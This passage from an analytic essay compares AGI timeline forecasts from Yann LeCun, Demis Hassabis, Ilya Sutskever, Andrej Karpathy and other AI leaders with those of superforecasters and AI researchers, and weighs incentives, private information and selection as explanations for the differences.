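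An LLM might still pick up a world model from everything that people have written about the world. LeCun's reason for doubting this is a calculation that he repeated in an interview reported by IT之家's *杨立昆：仅靠文本训练AI永远无法达到人类水平智能* (2026). A large model trains on 20 to 30 trillion tokens of about three bytes each, which comes to roughly 100 terabytes and includes almost all public text on the internet. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and the optic nerves carry about 2 megabytes a second:

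16,000 hours × 3,600 seconds × 2 megabytes ≈ 115 terabytes

A small child has therefore taken in as much data through sight alone as the largest LLMs take in from text.

This calculation is the weakest part of his argument. Bytes are a poor measure of how much there is to learn, since one moment of vision looks almost the same as the next, while a physics textbook holds the results of centuries of work in a few megabytes. People born blind also reach human-level intelligence without any of those 115 terabytes. The calculation also counts only text as training data for AI, but AI companies already train their models on images and video.

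LeCun has a better argument, which is that the method behind LLMs doesn't transfer to video. A language model can assign a probability to every possible next token because its vocabulary has only perhaps 100,000 tokens. Nobody can do the same for the next frame of a video. Even a picture of 10 by 10 pixels, each either black or white, has 2¹⁰⁰ possible versions, more than a million trillion trillion. Most of the detail in a real frame, such as the exact movement of every leaf on a tree, is also impossible to predict from earlier frames. Developers have tried cutting video into small squares and treating them like words, but LeCun says this doesn't work very well.

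#### What JEPA predicts instead

LeCun's alternative is the *joint embedding predictive architecture* (JEPA), which doesn't try to predict the frame. During training, a network called an encoder turns the part of the video that the system has seen, x, into an abstract description, E(x). It also turns the part that comes next, y, into a description, E(y). A second network, the predictor P, tries to work out the second description from the first. Training adjusts both networks to reduce the error

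‖P(E(x)) − E(y)‖

The encoder can omit the leaves from its description if their movement is unpredictable. LeCun compares this with the gas law PV = nRT, which relates a gas's pressure to its temperature and volume while ignoring the positions of individual molecules.

Such a system can predict perfectly without learning anything if its encoder gives every video the same description. Researchers call this collapse, and preventing it is much of the difficulty of JEPA. The training has to push the encoder to keep as much information as it can while still making prediction possible.

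LeCun's approach has produced some results. V-JEPA 2, which his team at Meta presented in June 2025, learned from more than a million hours of internet video and then from less than 62 hours of robot video. According to the abstract reproduced in Language Log's *AMI not AGI?*, it could then plan the movements of robot arms in two laboratories to pick up objects and put them down, without any training data from those arms. This is planning with a learned world model, as LeCun proposes, but the task is far simpler than clearing a dinner table. The team also connected V-JEPA 2 to a language model to answer questions about videos, which suggests that the two technologies may work best together.

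### The case that language models will get there anyway

People who expect LLM-based systems to reach human level can accept much of LeCun's argument and still disagree about the date, on the grounds that he is describing pure LLMs and companies stopped relying on those some time ago. Developers now train models with rewards for programs that run and proofs that pass a check, let the models use tools, and have them explore many solutions before answering. LeCun told Manyika that systems that search in this way are no longer pure LLMs.

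LeCun's claim about LLMs also varies in strength. The Next Web's *Meta’s AI chief* (2024) reports that in April 2024 he argued they would never reach human-level intelligence. On other occasions he has said only that scaling up LLMs won't be enough, or that training on text alone won't be enough. A human-level system with an LLM at its centre and a world model attached would refute the first claim but neither of the others.

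The most serious challenge to LeCun's date is the automation of AI research. This work takes place almost entirely on computers, so an AI doesn't need physical skills such as clearing a table to do it. If LLM-based systems become good enough at writing code, running experiments and testing new architectures, they could help to invent whatever they lack, including a world model. LeCun has conceded part of the premise. AI research depends heavily on mathematics and software development, the two areas he excepted when he said in Seoul in October 2026 that current AI mostly reproduces existing human knowledge, as 박 (2026) reports in *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박*.

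LeCun thinks human-level AI needs a few conceptual breakthroughs that better engineering can't replace. He expects people to remain in charge of research for a long time, with AI in the role of a diligent PhD student. Tom Zahavy, a researcher at Google DeepMind, has made a related argument that LLMs can't replace human genius because they lack creative leaps. The disagreement is therefore partly about how AI research progresses. Machines that code well should speed it up enormously if progress comes mostly from trying many things quickly, but they may help much less if it depends on rare new ideas.

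LeCun's technical argument gives a reason to think that a new method is necessary, but not how long it will take to invent. For the timing, he relies on history. He told Fridman that unforeseen problems would appear, and he told his audience at Brown that throughout AI's 70 years, the field had turned out harder than researchers thought. This is a reasonable use of a base rate, but for almost all of those years people did the research without much help from AI. If machines take over a large part of the work, the next breakthrough could come much faster than earlier ones.

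### A sceptic inside Meta

LeCun's career helps test the explanations for the usual order because he has forecast human-level AI while holding two very different jobs. He spent 12 years at Meta, five as founding director of its research laboratory, FAIR, and seven as chief AI scientist (Smith, 2025, *AI whiz Yann LeCun is already targeting a $3.5 billion valuation*). During this time, Meta built the Llama family of LLMs, and its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, made superintelligence the company's goal. LeCun joked in October 2024 that Zuckerberg kept asking him how long human-level AI would take.

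LeCun and Zuckerberg drew further apart in 2025. Llama 4 did worse than Meta had hoped, and Zuckerberg responded by concentrating on releasing LLMs and products quickly, according to Fortune (2025). He put Alexandr Wang, founder of the data company Scale AI, in charge of the new effort. In November, LeCun confirmed that he was leaving Meta. He said at Davos that the company's exclusive focus on LLMs had contributed to his decision, and that his doubts about them had made him unpopular at Meta.

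Meta's incentives don't explain LeCun's forecasts. The company was spending tens of billions of dollars on data centres for LLMs, which gave its chief AI scientist a strong reason to say that the money would soon produce human-level AI, but for years he said it wouldn't. His personal incentives differed somewhat from Meta's. He had founded a laboratory for long-term research, which is easier to justify if today's methods won't be enough. He had also worked on learning from video for at least ten years, and might have found it hard to accept that text was the better choice.

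The private information explanation is only slightly better. LeCun and Zuckerberg worked at the same company and could both see its unreleased models, yet they came to opposite conclusions, so access alone can't determine a leader's date. But LeCun may not have learned much from his access. Llama 4 lagged behind models from OpenAI and Google, and LeCun said in 2024 that FAIR no longer used LLMs. He has since said that he had no technical influence on Llama, according to French Tech Journal's *Yann LeCun on What Comes After LLMs*. He also didn't see unreleased work at OpenAI or Anthropic, so he would have missed any private evidence there that makes other leaders optimistic.

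Selection best fits his time at Meta. The company hired him in 2013, years before anyone was trying to build AGI out of LLMs, so it couldn't have chosen him for his optimism about them. He left when Meta committed to LLMs, which presumably made its leaders more optimistic about LLMs on average. Departures like this make a company's leaders more alike in their views even if nobody changes their mind, but one case can't show how often this happens.

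### A founder who profits from doubt

Capacity's *‘Don’t listen to CEOs’* (2026) reports that AMI Labs develops world models, mainly with JEPA, and raised $1.03 billion in its first funding round. The company was founded on the premise that language models alone won't reach human-level reasoning. Alexandre LeBrun is its chief executive and LeCun is its executive chairman, so LeCun now gains directly if investors, customers and recruits believe that LLMs are a dead end.

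LeCun has often attributed other people's forecasts to their commercial interests. At an event for FAIR's tenth anniversary, he dismissed an early date from Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, by saying that there was an AI war and Huang was "supplying the weapons", OODA Loop reports. In May 2026 he told Axios not to listen to chief executives because they have a vested interest in making their products seem powerful. The same reasoning applies to him now that he has a company to promote, whatever his exact title. But it can't explain the origin of his doubts, because he published his alternative in 2022 and had argued against LLMs for years before he had that interest. At most, it could make him slower to change his mind.

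Someone could make the incentives explanation fit any forecast LeCun made at Meta or AMI Labs. They could say that he was protecting FAIR at Meta and is protecting his start-up at AMI Labs. If he had forecast AGI by 2028 in either job, they could have attributed that to self-interest too. Because this reasoning could fit anyone's forecast, it explains little. To test it, we need to decide what each job rewards before looking at what he said.

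AMI Labs gives LeCun an incentive to doubt LLMs, but not to predict a late date for human-level AI, since investors would rather hear that world models will succeed soon. If incentives strongly influenced him, he should have become harsher about LLMs and more optimistic about his own approach after November 2025. He didn't become noticeably harsher, but he had already said "never" in 2024, so he could hardly have gone further. His forecast for human-level AI could easily have moved earlier, yet it stayed about ten years away. A few weeks after the company announced its funding, he told an audience at Brown that the problem was almost certainly much harder than people think.

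Commercial incentives may have influenced one of LeCun's predictions. According to French Tech Journal, he predicted in the spring of 2026 that the industry would recognise the shift away from LLMs by early 2027. He usually gives later dates, and recognition that soon would help AMI Labs. Incentives may affect what he says about his company's prospects more than what he says about human-level AI. AMI Labs will probably need more money before it has much to sell. If he moves his date for human-level AI earlier at that point without a matching advance in world models, the incentives explanation will look considerably stronger.

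## Which other AI company leaders give later dates than their peers?

Other well-known figures in the industry besides LeCun have given late dates. Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, gave one in January 2026. Ilya Sutskever and Andrej Karpathy, two of OpenAI's founders, had done so a few months earlier. Hassabis is the most useful case because he was running a leading AI company whose main product, Gemini, competes directly with OpenAI's and Anthropic's models. But by October 2026 his date had moved a long way and was close to other leaders' dates.

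### How Hassabis's date has moved

In April 2025 Google DeepMind published a paper on AGI safety, which the newsletter Import AI (2025) covered under the headline that DeepMind "sees AGI by 2030". The paper only called AGI by 2030 plausible, a much weaker claim. Two months later Hassabis said that AGI would let people colonise the galaxy "beginning in 2030" (Wilkins, 2025, *Google DeepMind CEO Says AI Will Let Us "Colonize the Galaxy"*). He is unlikely to have said this if he expected AGI well after 2030.

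He sounded more cautious at Davos in January 2026. According to Kahn, he called current systems "nowhere near" AGI and thought one or two more breakthroughs might be needed. He listed what they lacked, including long-term memory and the ability to learn continuously or from a few examples.

Hassabis gave two forecasts that week. In a joint appearance with Dario Amodei, he put the chance of AGI "within the decade" at 50%. He also said AGI would take five to ten years, which means 2031 to 2036. If "within the decade" meant by the end of 2030, the two forecasts are hard to reconcile, because AGI would have a 50% chance of arriving before the five-to-ten-year range began. If he meant within ten years, his median date was about 2036, the end of that range.

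Hassabis's subsequent forecasts all fell before that range or at its early end. In April he thought AGI very likely within five years. In June, at Stanford's business school, he said three to five years. His latest forecast, given to the *Wall Street Journal* in October, was two to three years. "I'm updating nearer and nearer," he told the newspaper. 澎湃新闻's *从“三到五年”到“两到三年”，哈萨比斯预测通用人工智能将更快出现* (2026) gives all three forecasts.

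| When | Hassabis's forecast | Implied date for AGI |
|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | AGI lets people start colonising the galaxy in 2030 | By 2030 |
| January 2026 | 50% chance "within the decade" | Median of 2030 or 2036, depending on the meaning |
| January 2026 | Five to ten years | 2031 to 2036 |
| April 2026 | Very likely within five years | By 2031 |
| June 2026 | Three to five years | 2029 to 2031 |
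| October 2026 | Two to three years | 2028 or 2029 |

InternetUA's *AGI може з’явитися до 2030 року* (2026) quotes a slightly different version of the June forecast, around 2030, give or take a year.

Most coverage in October described a change in Demis Hassabis's forecast from "three to five years" to "two to three years". Part of that change reflects the four months that had passed since June, and the actual dates moved about eight months earlier for the early end of his range and about twenty months earlier for the late end. The change since Davos is much larger, up to seven years for the late end. Kanchwala (2026), in *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years*, notes that news outlets disagree about his earlier dates, with some citing longer forecasts from Davos and from a February summit in India.

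### Was he a real exception in January?

At Davos, Hassabis defined AGI as a system with all the cognitive capabilities of humans, "and I mean all", including the creativity of the greatest scientists and artists. An AI that proves other people's conjectures doesn't meet this standard, because he thinks coming up with an important conjecture is much harder. InternetUA's *«Це вже скоро»: глава Google DeepMind змінив прогноз щодо появи загального ШІ* (2026) reports that in October he still stressed original ideas, consistent thinking and the word "general".

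He has also proposed what he calls the Einstein Test. Developers would train a system only on knowledge available up to 1911 and see whether it could work out general relativity, as Einstein did by 1915. Passing would be remarkable, but a failure might reflect a lack of data rather than a lack of originality, because the world had produced far less text by 1911 than developers use to train today's models. The test also covers only one of the many abilities in his definition.

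Amodei's powerful AI is a somewhat easier milestone than Hassabis's, since it only has to excel in most relevant fields. At their joint appearance in January, Amodei expected Nobel-level research in several fields within two years. Hassabis's later date could therefore come partly from his stricter definition. That is unlikely to be the whole reason, because Hassabis also thought AI still needed new breakthroughs, while Amodei expected rapid progress from existing methods. Hassabis was probably a real exception among company leaders, but by less than the three to eight years between his date and Amodei's.

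It is less clear whether Hassabis gave a later date than forecasting platforms. The Metaculus median of 2033 falls near the middle of his range, so he followed the usual order if his median was 2030 but not if it was 2036. Comparing the milestones doesn't resolve this either, because the Metaculus question includes robotics, which he doesn't mention, but not the scientific originality he requires.

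By October, Hassabis was no longer much of an exception. Kanchwala notes that Amodei had once given the same forecast of "two to three years", but Amodei said it in January 2025, so he meant 2027 or early 2028, while Hassabis means 2028 or 2029. We can infer very little from a difference of a year or two between people who define AGI differently.

### What might have changed his mind

Hassabis used essentially the same definition of AGI in January and October, so the definition can't explain the change in his forecast. He must have become more optimistic about reaching AGI, or more willing to say so.

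澎湃新闻 suggests that part of the reason was progress at Isomorphic Labs, the drug discovery company he also runs. In February 2026 Isomorphic reported that its new system was more than twice as accurate as the earlier AlphaFold 3 at predicting how proteins bind to drug-like molecules in the hardest cases. The result is impressive but is weak evidence about AGI, since a system can be superb at modelling proteins without being able to do anything else.

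Hassabis's incentives also changed. *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Koray Kavukcuoglu replaced him as head of Google DeepMind in August. Hassabis gave his earliest date after handing over that job, which had given him the most reason to promote Gemini. But he still had a company whose investors had put in $2.1 billion in May and would presumably welcome a forecast that AI would soon transform science. Alphabet, Google's parent company, also had more spending to justify than before, with nearly $205 billion going to infrastructure in 2026. None of these incentives appeared suddenly between January and April, when his forecast first moved. The simplest explanation is that AI improved faster than he had expected, which he could have noticed without private information.

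### Sutskever and Karpathy

Sutskever left OpenAI in 2024 and now leads Safe Superintelligence, a company set up to build superintelligence without selling other products first. In November 2025 he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that AI that learns as well as a person, and then becomes superhuman, was 5 to 20 years away, or between 2030 and 2045. The early end of that range is only slightly later than Sam Altman's date, and the late end is close to the researchers' date of 2047.

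Sutskever has in mind a system that could learn any job, like a very gifted student, but would not know how to do every job when it was released. He argued that humans aren't AGIs in the usual sense, because they lack huge amounts of knowledge and learn what they need as they go. This milestone could come earlier than one that requires a machine to do every job already, so a stricter definition doesn't explain his late date. He thinks current models generalise far worse than people do, meaning they cope badly with situations unlike their training, and that fixing this will take new research rather than more computing power.

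Karpathy told Patel in October 2025 that AGI was about a decade away, or roughly 2035. He defined AGI as OpenAI had in its early days, as a system that can do any economically valuable task at least as well as a person, and complained that people had since weakened the definition by dropping physical work. He thought current AI agents could not yet replace an employee because they couldn't remember what they had learned on the job, used computers poorly and weren't intelligent enough. He based his estimate of about ten years to fix these problems on some fifteen years of watching predictions in the field succeed and fail.

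Karpathy is a weaker case than the others because he was running Eureka Labs, an education start-up, rather than a frontier AI company. He described himself as far more pessimistic than people at AI parties in San Francisco, but quite optimistic compared with people who dismiss AI. His date is two years later than the Metaculus median from a few months afterwards and twelve years earlier than the researchers' date for HLMI.

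Both forecasts date from 2025, before AI began to do much of the research at leading companies. Altman and Amodei were already giving much earlier dates.

### Leaders who reject the term

Satya Nadella, the head of Microsoft, sounds like a sceptic but hasn't given a late date. He told Patel in February 2025 that companies' claims to have reached AGI were "nonsensical benchmark hacking", and that the real test would be the world economy growing at 10% a year. This would be a far more demanding milestone than AGI, because businesses would have to adopt the technology on a huge scale, and Nadella didn't predict when it would happen.

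He also had a commercial reason to object when companies claimed to have built AGI. Microsoft's licence to OpenAI's technology excluded AGI at the time, so Microsoft could have lost valuable rights if OpenAI had announced that it had built AGI.

Arthur Mensch, who leads the French AI company Mistral, told the *New York Times* in April 2024 that he didn't believe in AGI, and compared talk of it to talk of creating God. Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist who founded World Labs to build AI that understands three-dimensional space, said in October 2024 that she didn't know what AGI meant. Neither remark implies a date, and neither does LeCun's dislike of the term, so this evidence isn't enough to count Mensch or Li as exceptions.

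### What do the late forecasters have in common?

| Who and when | Role at the time | Access to frontier models | Commercial position | Milestone | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hassabis, January 2026 | Head of Google DeepMind | Full access to his own lab's | Sells a frontier language model | All human cognitive abilities | 2031 to 2036 |
| Sutskever, November 2025 | Head of Safe Superintelligence | Only his own company's work | No product, funded for long-term research | AI that learns as well as a person | 2030 to 2045 |
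| Karpathy, October 2025 | Head of Eureka Labs | Presumably public models only | No frontier model to sell | Any economically valuable task | About 2035 |
| Nadella, February 2025 | Head of Microsoft | Early access to OpenAI's | Sells services built on OpenAI's models | Economic growth of 10% a year | None |

A strict definition of AGI accompanies a late date for Hassabis and Karpathy, but not for Sutskever. The dates match the leaders' commercial positions somewhat better. Sutskever and Karpathy, like LeCun, had no frontier language model to sell, and Sutskever's company benefits if investors believe that new ideas matter more than enormous data centres. Hassabis is an exception, since he was selling Gemini. But he had less need than Altman or Amodei to attract investors with promises of AGI, because Google's other businesses make a lot of money.

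All three people who gave late dates are researchers by background, as is LeCun. Altman and Elon Musk are not. But Amodei is also a researcher, and he gives one of the earliest dates. Among these seven people there are five researchers, and all four of those with late dates are in that group. If background made no difference, the chance of this would be the number of ways to choose four people from the five researchers, divided by the number of ways to choose four from all seven:

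5 / 35 = 1/7

A coincidence with a one-in-seven chance isn't surprising, especially when the seven people are famous for their views on AGI.

The forecasters who gave later dates all thought that current methods lacked something important, and Hassabis, Sutskever and Karpathy all mentioned the ability to keep learning after training. That is a reason for their dates, but it doesn't explain why they hold this belief and Amodei doesn't. It does make their forecasts easier to check than a date alone. If companies solve continual learning and the three don't move their dates earlier, the lack of that ability wasn't what made them cautious.

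### Is AI already speeding up research at Google DeepMind?

People inside a company can disagree even about what is happening there now. In October 2026, Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) concluded that there was "no significant end-to-end acceleration" of AI research and development. Google found that AI was automating some of the work but humans remained involved. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (2026) reported that the company's internal index of AI capabilities had risen at a steady rate. Argon, the first of the Gemini 4 models, scored above the trend, which Google attributed to more computing power and organisational investment.

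Seven weeks later Kavukcuoglu gave an interview to the *Financial Times*. The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) reports that he described recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps build its successors, as a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities. Google had released four Gemini 4 models between 13 October and 18 November.

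The two accounts differ less than they seem to. Faisal notes that the interview contains no direct quotation of Kavukcuoglu using the words "recursive self-improvement", and no figure for how much it helped. According to Radar Digital's *Google DeepMind advances in recursive AI self-improvement* (2026), Kavukcuoglu had said on DeepMind's own podcast ten days earlier that AI agents controlled part of the computing power for developing the next Gemini models, but that the lab was still far from a complete loop without people.

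AI can also do a great deal of the work without speeding up the whole process much. The share of code changes at the lab with heavy AI involvement rose from about 44% in April to 91% in September, but around 88% of changes still needed repeated human guidance or contributions. If engineers spend their time checking and redirecting AI, their attention limits the pace. An earlier example shows how a large gain in one place can shrink overall. In 2025 DeepMind's coding agent AlphaEvolve made a key part of Gemini's software 23% faster, which cut training time by only about 1%. A 23% increase in speed saves about 19% of the time that a component takes, so this component must have accounted for roughly 5% of the total:

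0.01 / 0.19 ≈ 0.05

Some disagreement remains, because Google credited Argon's strong results to computing power and investment, while Kavukcuoglu gave AI much of the credit for the Gemini 4 family as a whole. The two accounts were for different audiences. If Google had reported rapid acceleration in a safety assessment, it would have raised awkward questions about whether the company could still control the process. Kavukcuoglu was speaking after investors had wiped about half a trillion dollars off Alphabet's value in a day over its spending, so he had good reason to show that the money was producing results.

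#### What this means for private information

Hassabis moved his date to 2028 or 2029 in the same month that Google reported no significant acceleration of its research from AI. If private evidence from his old lab prompted the change, it probably wasn't evidence of such a speedup there. Other labs may have seen something different, as METR's November estimate of faster progress at Anthropic suggests. Some of the disagreement between Hassabis and Amodei may therefore come from differences in their private information.

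But people who see the same private information can also remain far apart. Suppose one leader starts with an 80% chance of AGI by 2030 (odds of 4 to 1) and another with 20% (odds of 1 to 4). Both then see an unreleased model that is twice as likely to exist if AGI is coming by 2030 as if it isn't. Each should double their odds, which takes the first leader to 89% and the second to 33%. If the model were instead a hundred times as likely to exist, they would end up at almost 100% and 96%.

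The disagreement in January suggests that unreleased models did not provide evidence nearly that strong, at least at Google DeepMind. Private information could still have made every leader's date somewhat earlier, but it can't have been strong enough to override leaders' existing views about whether current methods would work. Selection could therefore still explain much of why leaders give early dates.

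### Are these few names representative?

Hassabis, Sutskever and Karpathy show that a person can lead an AI company, or have helped to found one, without expecting AGI within a few years. This section includes them because they gave late dates, so their forecasts don't indicate how common such dates are among executives.

Neither the leaders who give later dates nor those who give early ones, such as Altman, Amodei and Musk, are a random sample, and the press gives more attention to a forecast of AGI in three years than in fifteen. 80,000 Hours says company leaders expect AGI in two to five years, but it doesn't say how many leaders this covers or how it chose them.

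Where company leaders fall in the usual order can depend on which leaders are counted. At the end of January 2026, the most recent dates from Musk, Amodei, Altman and Hassabis had a median of about 2028, five years before the Metaculus median. Adding LeCun, Karpathy and Sutskever moves the median to Hassabis's date of 2031 to 2036, and the gap between leaders and Metaculus almost disappears. These dates come from loose remarks rather than 50% forecasts, and three of the seven people were not running companies with a frontier language model. Among the heads of companies that had one, early dates were still more common. A survey asking all of them for a 50% date under one definition would be much better evidence and would need only about a dozen replies.

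## Do superforecasters expect AGI later than AI researchers do?

Most superforecasters have no AI company to promote, and they earned the title by forecasting geopolitics rather than through an interest in AI. If incentives and enthusiasm make AGI forecasts early, superforecasters should give later dates. In 2022, their dates were later than those of the experts who forecast alongside them. By 2026, on another panel, superforecasters gave slightly earlier dates than experts did.

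### How people become superforecasters

The term "superforecaster" comes from a forecasting tournament that IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence services, ran for four years. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) counts someone as a superforecaster if they ranked in the top 2% for accuracy in any year of that tournament, or if they later proved highly accurate on Good Judgment Open, a public forecasting site. Most of its superforecasters qualified through the tournament.

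A single top-2% finish could be luck. If 5,000 people guessed at random, 100 would finish in the top 2%. Lucky guessers should fall back to the average the next year, but Murphy and colleagues cite research in which superforecasters stayed accurate for several years.

However, forecasting AGI means predicting an unprecedented event in a technical field over a long period. Hadshar (2023) points out in *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* that there is little evidence that superforecasters keep their advantage under any of these conditions.

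### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) was the first to offer superforecasters a reward for accurate AGI forecasts. The Forecasting Research Institute ran it from June to October 2022. The 169 participants were 80 superforecasters and 89 experts. Some of the experts worked on AI, and others on nuclear weapons, biological risks or existential risk in general.

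The tournament had four stages. Participants first forecast alone, according to *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023). They then joined online groups made up only of superforecasters or only of experts. Later the organisers merged each group of superforecasters with a group of experts, who debated the questions again before revising their individual forecasts.

Because the organisers could not pay forecasters in 2022 for being right about 2100, they used reciprocal scoring for long-range questions. People also predicted what other skilled forecasters would say, and earned more the closer they came. The organisers gave prizes for good written explanations too. A drawback of reciprocal scoring is that it favours whatever people expect the consensus to be. During the tournament, the spread of the superforecasters' dates for advanced AI shrank by 38%, while the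 spread of the AI experts' dates grew by 35%. The superforecasters may have learned from each other, or they may have moved towards the answer they thought others would give.

Participants considered two milestones close to AGI. For one, they estimated the chance that Nick Bostrom, a philosopher known for his work on superintelligence, would affirm by a given year that AGI exists. For the other, they gave a date for "advanced AI", meaning a single system that could do four things:

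- reliably pass a two-hour Turing test in which the judges try hard to expose it;
- answer questions well across many fields of expertise;
- solve programming problems of the kind that employers set in interviews;
- learn the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* in no more than 100 hours of play.

| Group | Bostrom affirms AGI by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 | Median date for advanced AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
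| Superforecasters | 1% | 20.5% | 74.8% | 2060 |
| All experts | 3% | 45.5% | 85% | 2046 |
| AI experts only | 9% | 46% | 87% | 2046 |

The superforecasters were later on both. A straight line between their forecasts for 2050 and 2100 gives a 50% chance that Bostrom affirms AGI by about 2077:

2050 + 50 × (50 − 20.5) / (74.8 − 20.5) ≈ 2077

The same calculation gives about 2055 for the AI experts. But only five AI experts answered the Bostrom question and only nine gave a date for advanced AI, so either figure could have changed a lot with a few more participants. The wider group of experts provides slightly stronger evidence, with 12 to 15 answers on the Bostrom question and 23 or 24 on advanced AI, and its forecasts for 2050 and beyond were almost the same. About 30 superforecasters answered each question.

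#### Were they later than researchers at large?

The tournament's experts were a small group who mostly worked on catastrophic risks. ESPAI covers far more AI researchers, and its median date for HLMI in 2022 was 2060, the same as the superforecasters' date for advanced AI. On dates alone, the superforecasters' date was 14 years later than the tournament experts' date but no later than that of researchers in general.

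The milestones don't match, however. A system could meet all four criteria for advanced AI without being able to cook a meal or repair a roof, whereas HLMI requires machines to do every task, and more cheaply than people. Researchers would presumably have given an earlier date for advanced AI, which would put their forecast before the superforecasters'. A real exception is therefore likely, but nobody can say how large it was. The same survey's date for full automation of labour was 2164, a century after its date for HLMI, although the two milestones are similar, so the HLMI date is a poor guide to the date researchers would have given for advanced AI.

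Superforecasters and researchers may also tie at 2060 partly because some superforecasters deferred to the 2022 survey of researchers. Participants looked at other people's forecasts, and Hadshar reproduces one team's notes, which cite the survey with a date of 2059.

The comparison with forecasting platforms is much clearer. When the XPT closed on 31 October 2022, Metaculus had two AGI questions, with median dates of 2028 for the easier one and 2040 for the harder one. The XPT's criteria for advanced AI fall between the two in difficulty, so Metaculus forecasters would presumably have given it a date between 2028 and 2040. The superforecasters' date was at least 20 years later.

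Superforecasters have no fixed place in the usual order. Their forecasts didn't resemble those of the keen forecasters on Metaculus, although many people would expect them to, so forecasting skill is unlikely to explain the early dates on forecasting platforms. A more likely explanation is an interest in AI, which 80,000 Hours suspects is unusually common on Metaculus.

#### The same people, asked differently

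After the tournament, participants completed a survey between November 2022 and February 2023, without rewards or discussion. This time the milestone was cheap AI that could fully substitute for human labour, or that transformed the world just as profoundly. The median probability of reaching it by 2070 was 13% among the 78 superforecasters who answered and 20% among the 23 AI experts.

The superforecasters' earlier answers about Bostrom imply a chance of about 42% by 2070, again using a straight line. Changing the milestone therefore moved their forecast by 29 percentage points, while superforecasters and AI experts differed by only 7 points on the new milestone. Similarly, researchers in ESPAI gave far later dates when the question covered all human labour.

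The answers weren't very consistent. About 26% of superforecasters gave AGI at least an even chance by 2070, but about 38% agreed that it would arise within 50 years, or by 2072. Among experts the figures were 36% and 61%. The superforecasters also gave a 3.8% chance that the world economy would grow by more than 15% in some year before 2070, but only a 3% chance that it would do so before 2100. These forecasts can't both be right, because any year before 2070 is also before 2100. The difference is small, but it suggests that many participants had no settled date in mind and worked one out for each question.

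Some of the superforecasters' caution concerned things that are easier to observe than AGI. Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the funder Open Philanthropy, built a model that estimates how much computing power it would take to train transformative AI and when somebody could afford it. In 2020 the model gave a 46% chance that this much computing power would be attainable by 2050. The superforecasters expected inputs such as the price of computing to improve more slowly than Cotra did. When the Forecasting Research Institute put their forecasts into the model but kept Cotra's estimate of the computing power required, the chance fell to about 20%.

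They also doubted that the ingredients would be enough. With their inputs, the model implied about a 35% chance of transformative AI by 2070, but their direct forecast was the 3.8% given above.

### Samotsvety, a skilled group with early dates

Samotsvety is a small forecasting group whose track record, like that of the superforecasters, comes mostly from short-range questions. In January 2023, eight of its members forecast AGI, which they defined as a system that could pass a Turing test against a very knowledgeable person with experts on call. The group gave a 31% chance of AGI by 2030, 63% by 2050 and 81% by 2100 (Samotsvety, 2023). Its 50% date was 2041, 19 years earlier than both the latest ESPAI date for HLMI and the XPT superforecasters' date for advanced AI.

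The pooling method makes little difference here. 2041 is the mean of eight median dates that ranged from 2034 to 2060. The median of those dates is 2038, and a straight line between the group's probabilities for 2030 and 2050 gives 2042. The milestone also isn't much easier than the XPT's. The AI doesn't have to write programs or play a game, but the human opponent is stronger.

The date of the forecast matters more. When Samotsvety had last published a similar forecast, in late 2022, it gave AGI a 32% chance by late 2042 and 73% by 2100. A straight line between those points reaches 50% around 2068. The true median was probably somewhat earlier, since most forecasters think AGI more likely in the 2050s than in the 2090s, but it may have been quite close to the XPT superforecasters' date. Samotsvety's estimate of the chance of AGI by the early 2040s rose from about a third to a half within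 months, though it described the old numbers as "a bit lower" than the new ones.

The members were almost the same both times, so turnover can't explain much of the difference. Members said they had thought about the subject for longer, had spent time using the latest AI systems and had seen new investment. They also relied less on base rates, including Laplace's law, and more on picturing how AI might progress year by year.

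Laplace's law estimates the chance that something will happen when it has never happened before. If people have tried for n years without success, the chance of success within the next m years is

m / (n + m + 1)

If AI research began in 1956, people had been trying to build AGI for 67 years by the start of 2023. The formula then gives a 19/87, or about 22%, chance of AGI in the 19 years to the end of 2041, and the chance does not reach 50% until about 2090. The formula ignores the progress researchers have made, so a forecaster who relies less on it and more on recent models will almost always move to an earlier date.

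Samotsvety acknowledged that members who found AI interesting might have been more likely to take part. That could explain why the group expected AGI earlier than the XPT superforecasters did, though it can't explain the change between rounds.

### Why superforecasters and experts disagree about timing

Members of the XPT teams gave much the same account of their differences. One team wrote that some of its forecasters projected from the impressive models of the previous year or two and expected AGI within a decade. Others looked at the longer history, in which people had made optimistic predictions about AI for about 75 years and kept running into unexpected problems. Both groups knew about the new models and the old failures but weighted them differently.

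#### Eight weeks of argument

The Forecasting Research Institute then tested whether longer discussion would bring people's views closer together. In April and May 2023 it recruited 11 people who were worried that AI might cause an existential catastrophe and 11 who were sceptical. All the worried participants were experts, and nine of the sceptics were superforecasters. Over eight weeks, the typical sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the typical worried participant spent 31.

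The Forecasting Research Institute reported that by the end, each side could summarise the other's arguments well, but their forecasts had barely converged. The worried group's estimate of the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 fell from 25% to 20%, and the sceptics' estimate rose from 0.10% to 0.12%.

The two groups agreed much more about whether powerful AI would arrive. The sceptics gave a 90% chance, and the worried group 88%, that by 2100 AI would exceed human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant domains. But the worried group's median date for AI displacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, while the sceptics' was 2450.

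In *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), an interview about the project, Karger, the institute's research director, says the most plausible explanation is that much of the disagreement is about when AI will become dangerous, rather than whether it will. The two groups gave fairly similar chances of AI causing some very bad outcome for humanity over the next thousand years, 40% among the worried and 30% among the sceptics.

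The sceptics tended to assume that the world changes slowly. Some thought that AI would also need strong physical abilities to have such large effects, or that many uncommon tasks would still require people. The worried group started from what happened to large mammals when humans arrived, and put more trust in multi-step theoretical arguments than the sceptics did.

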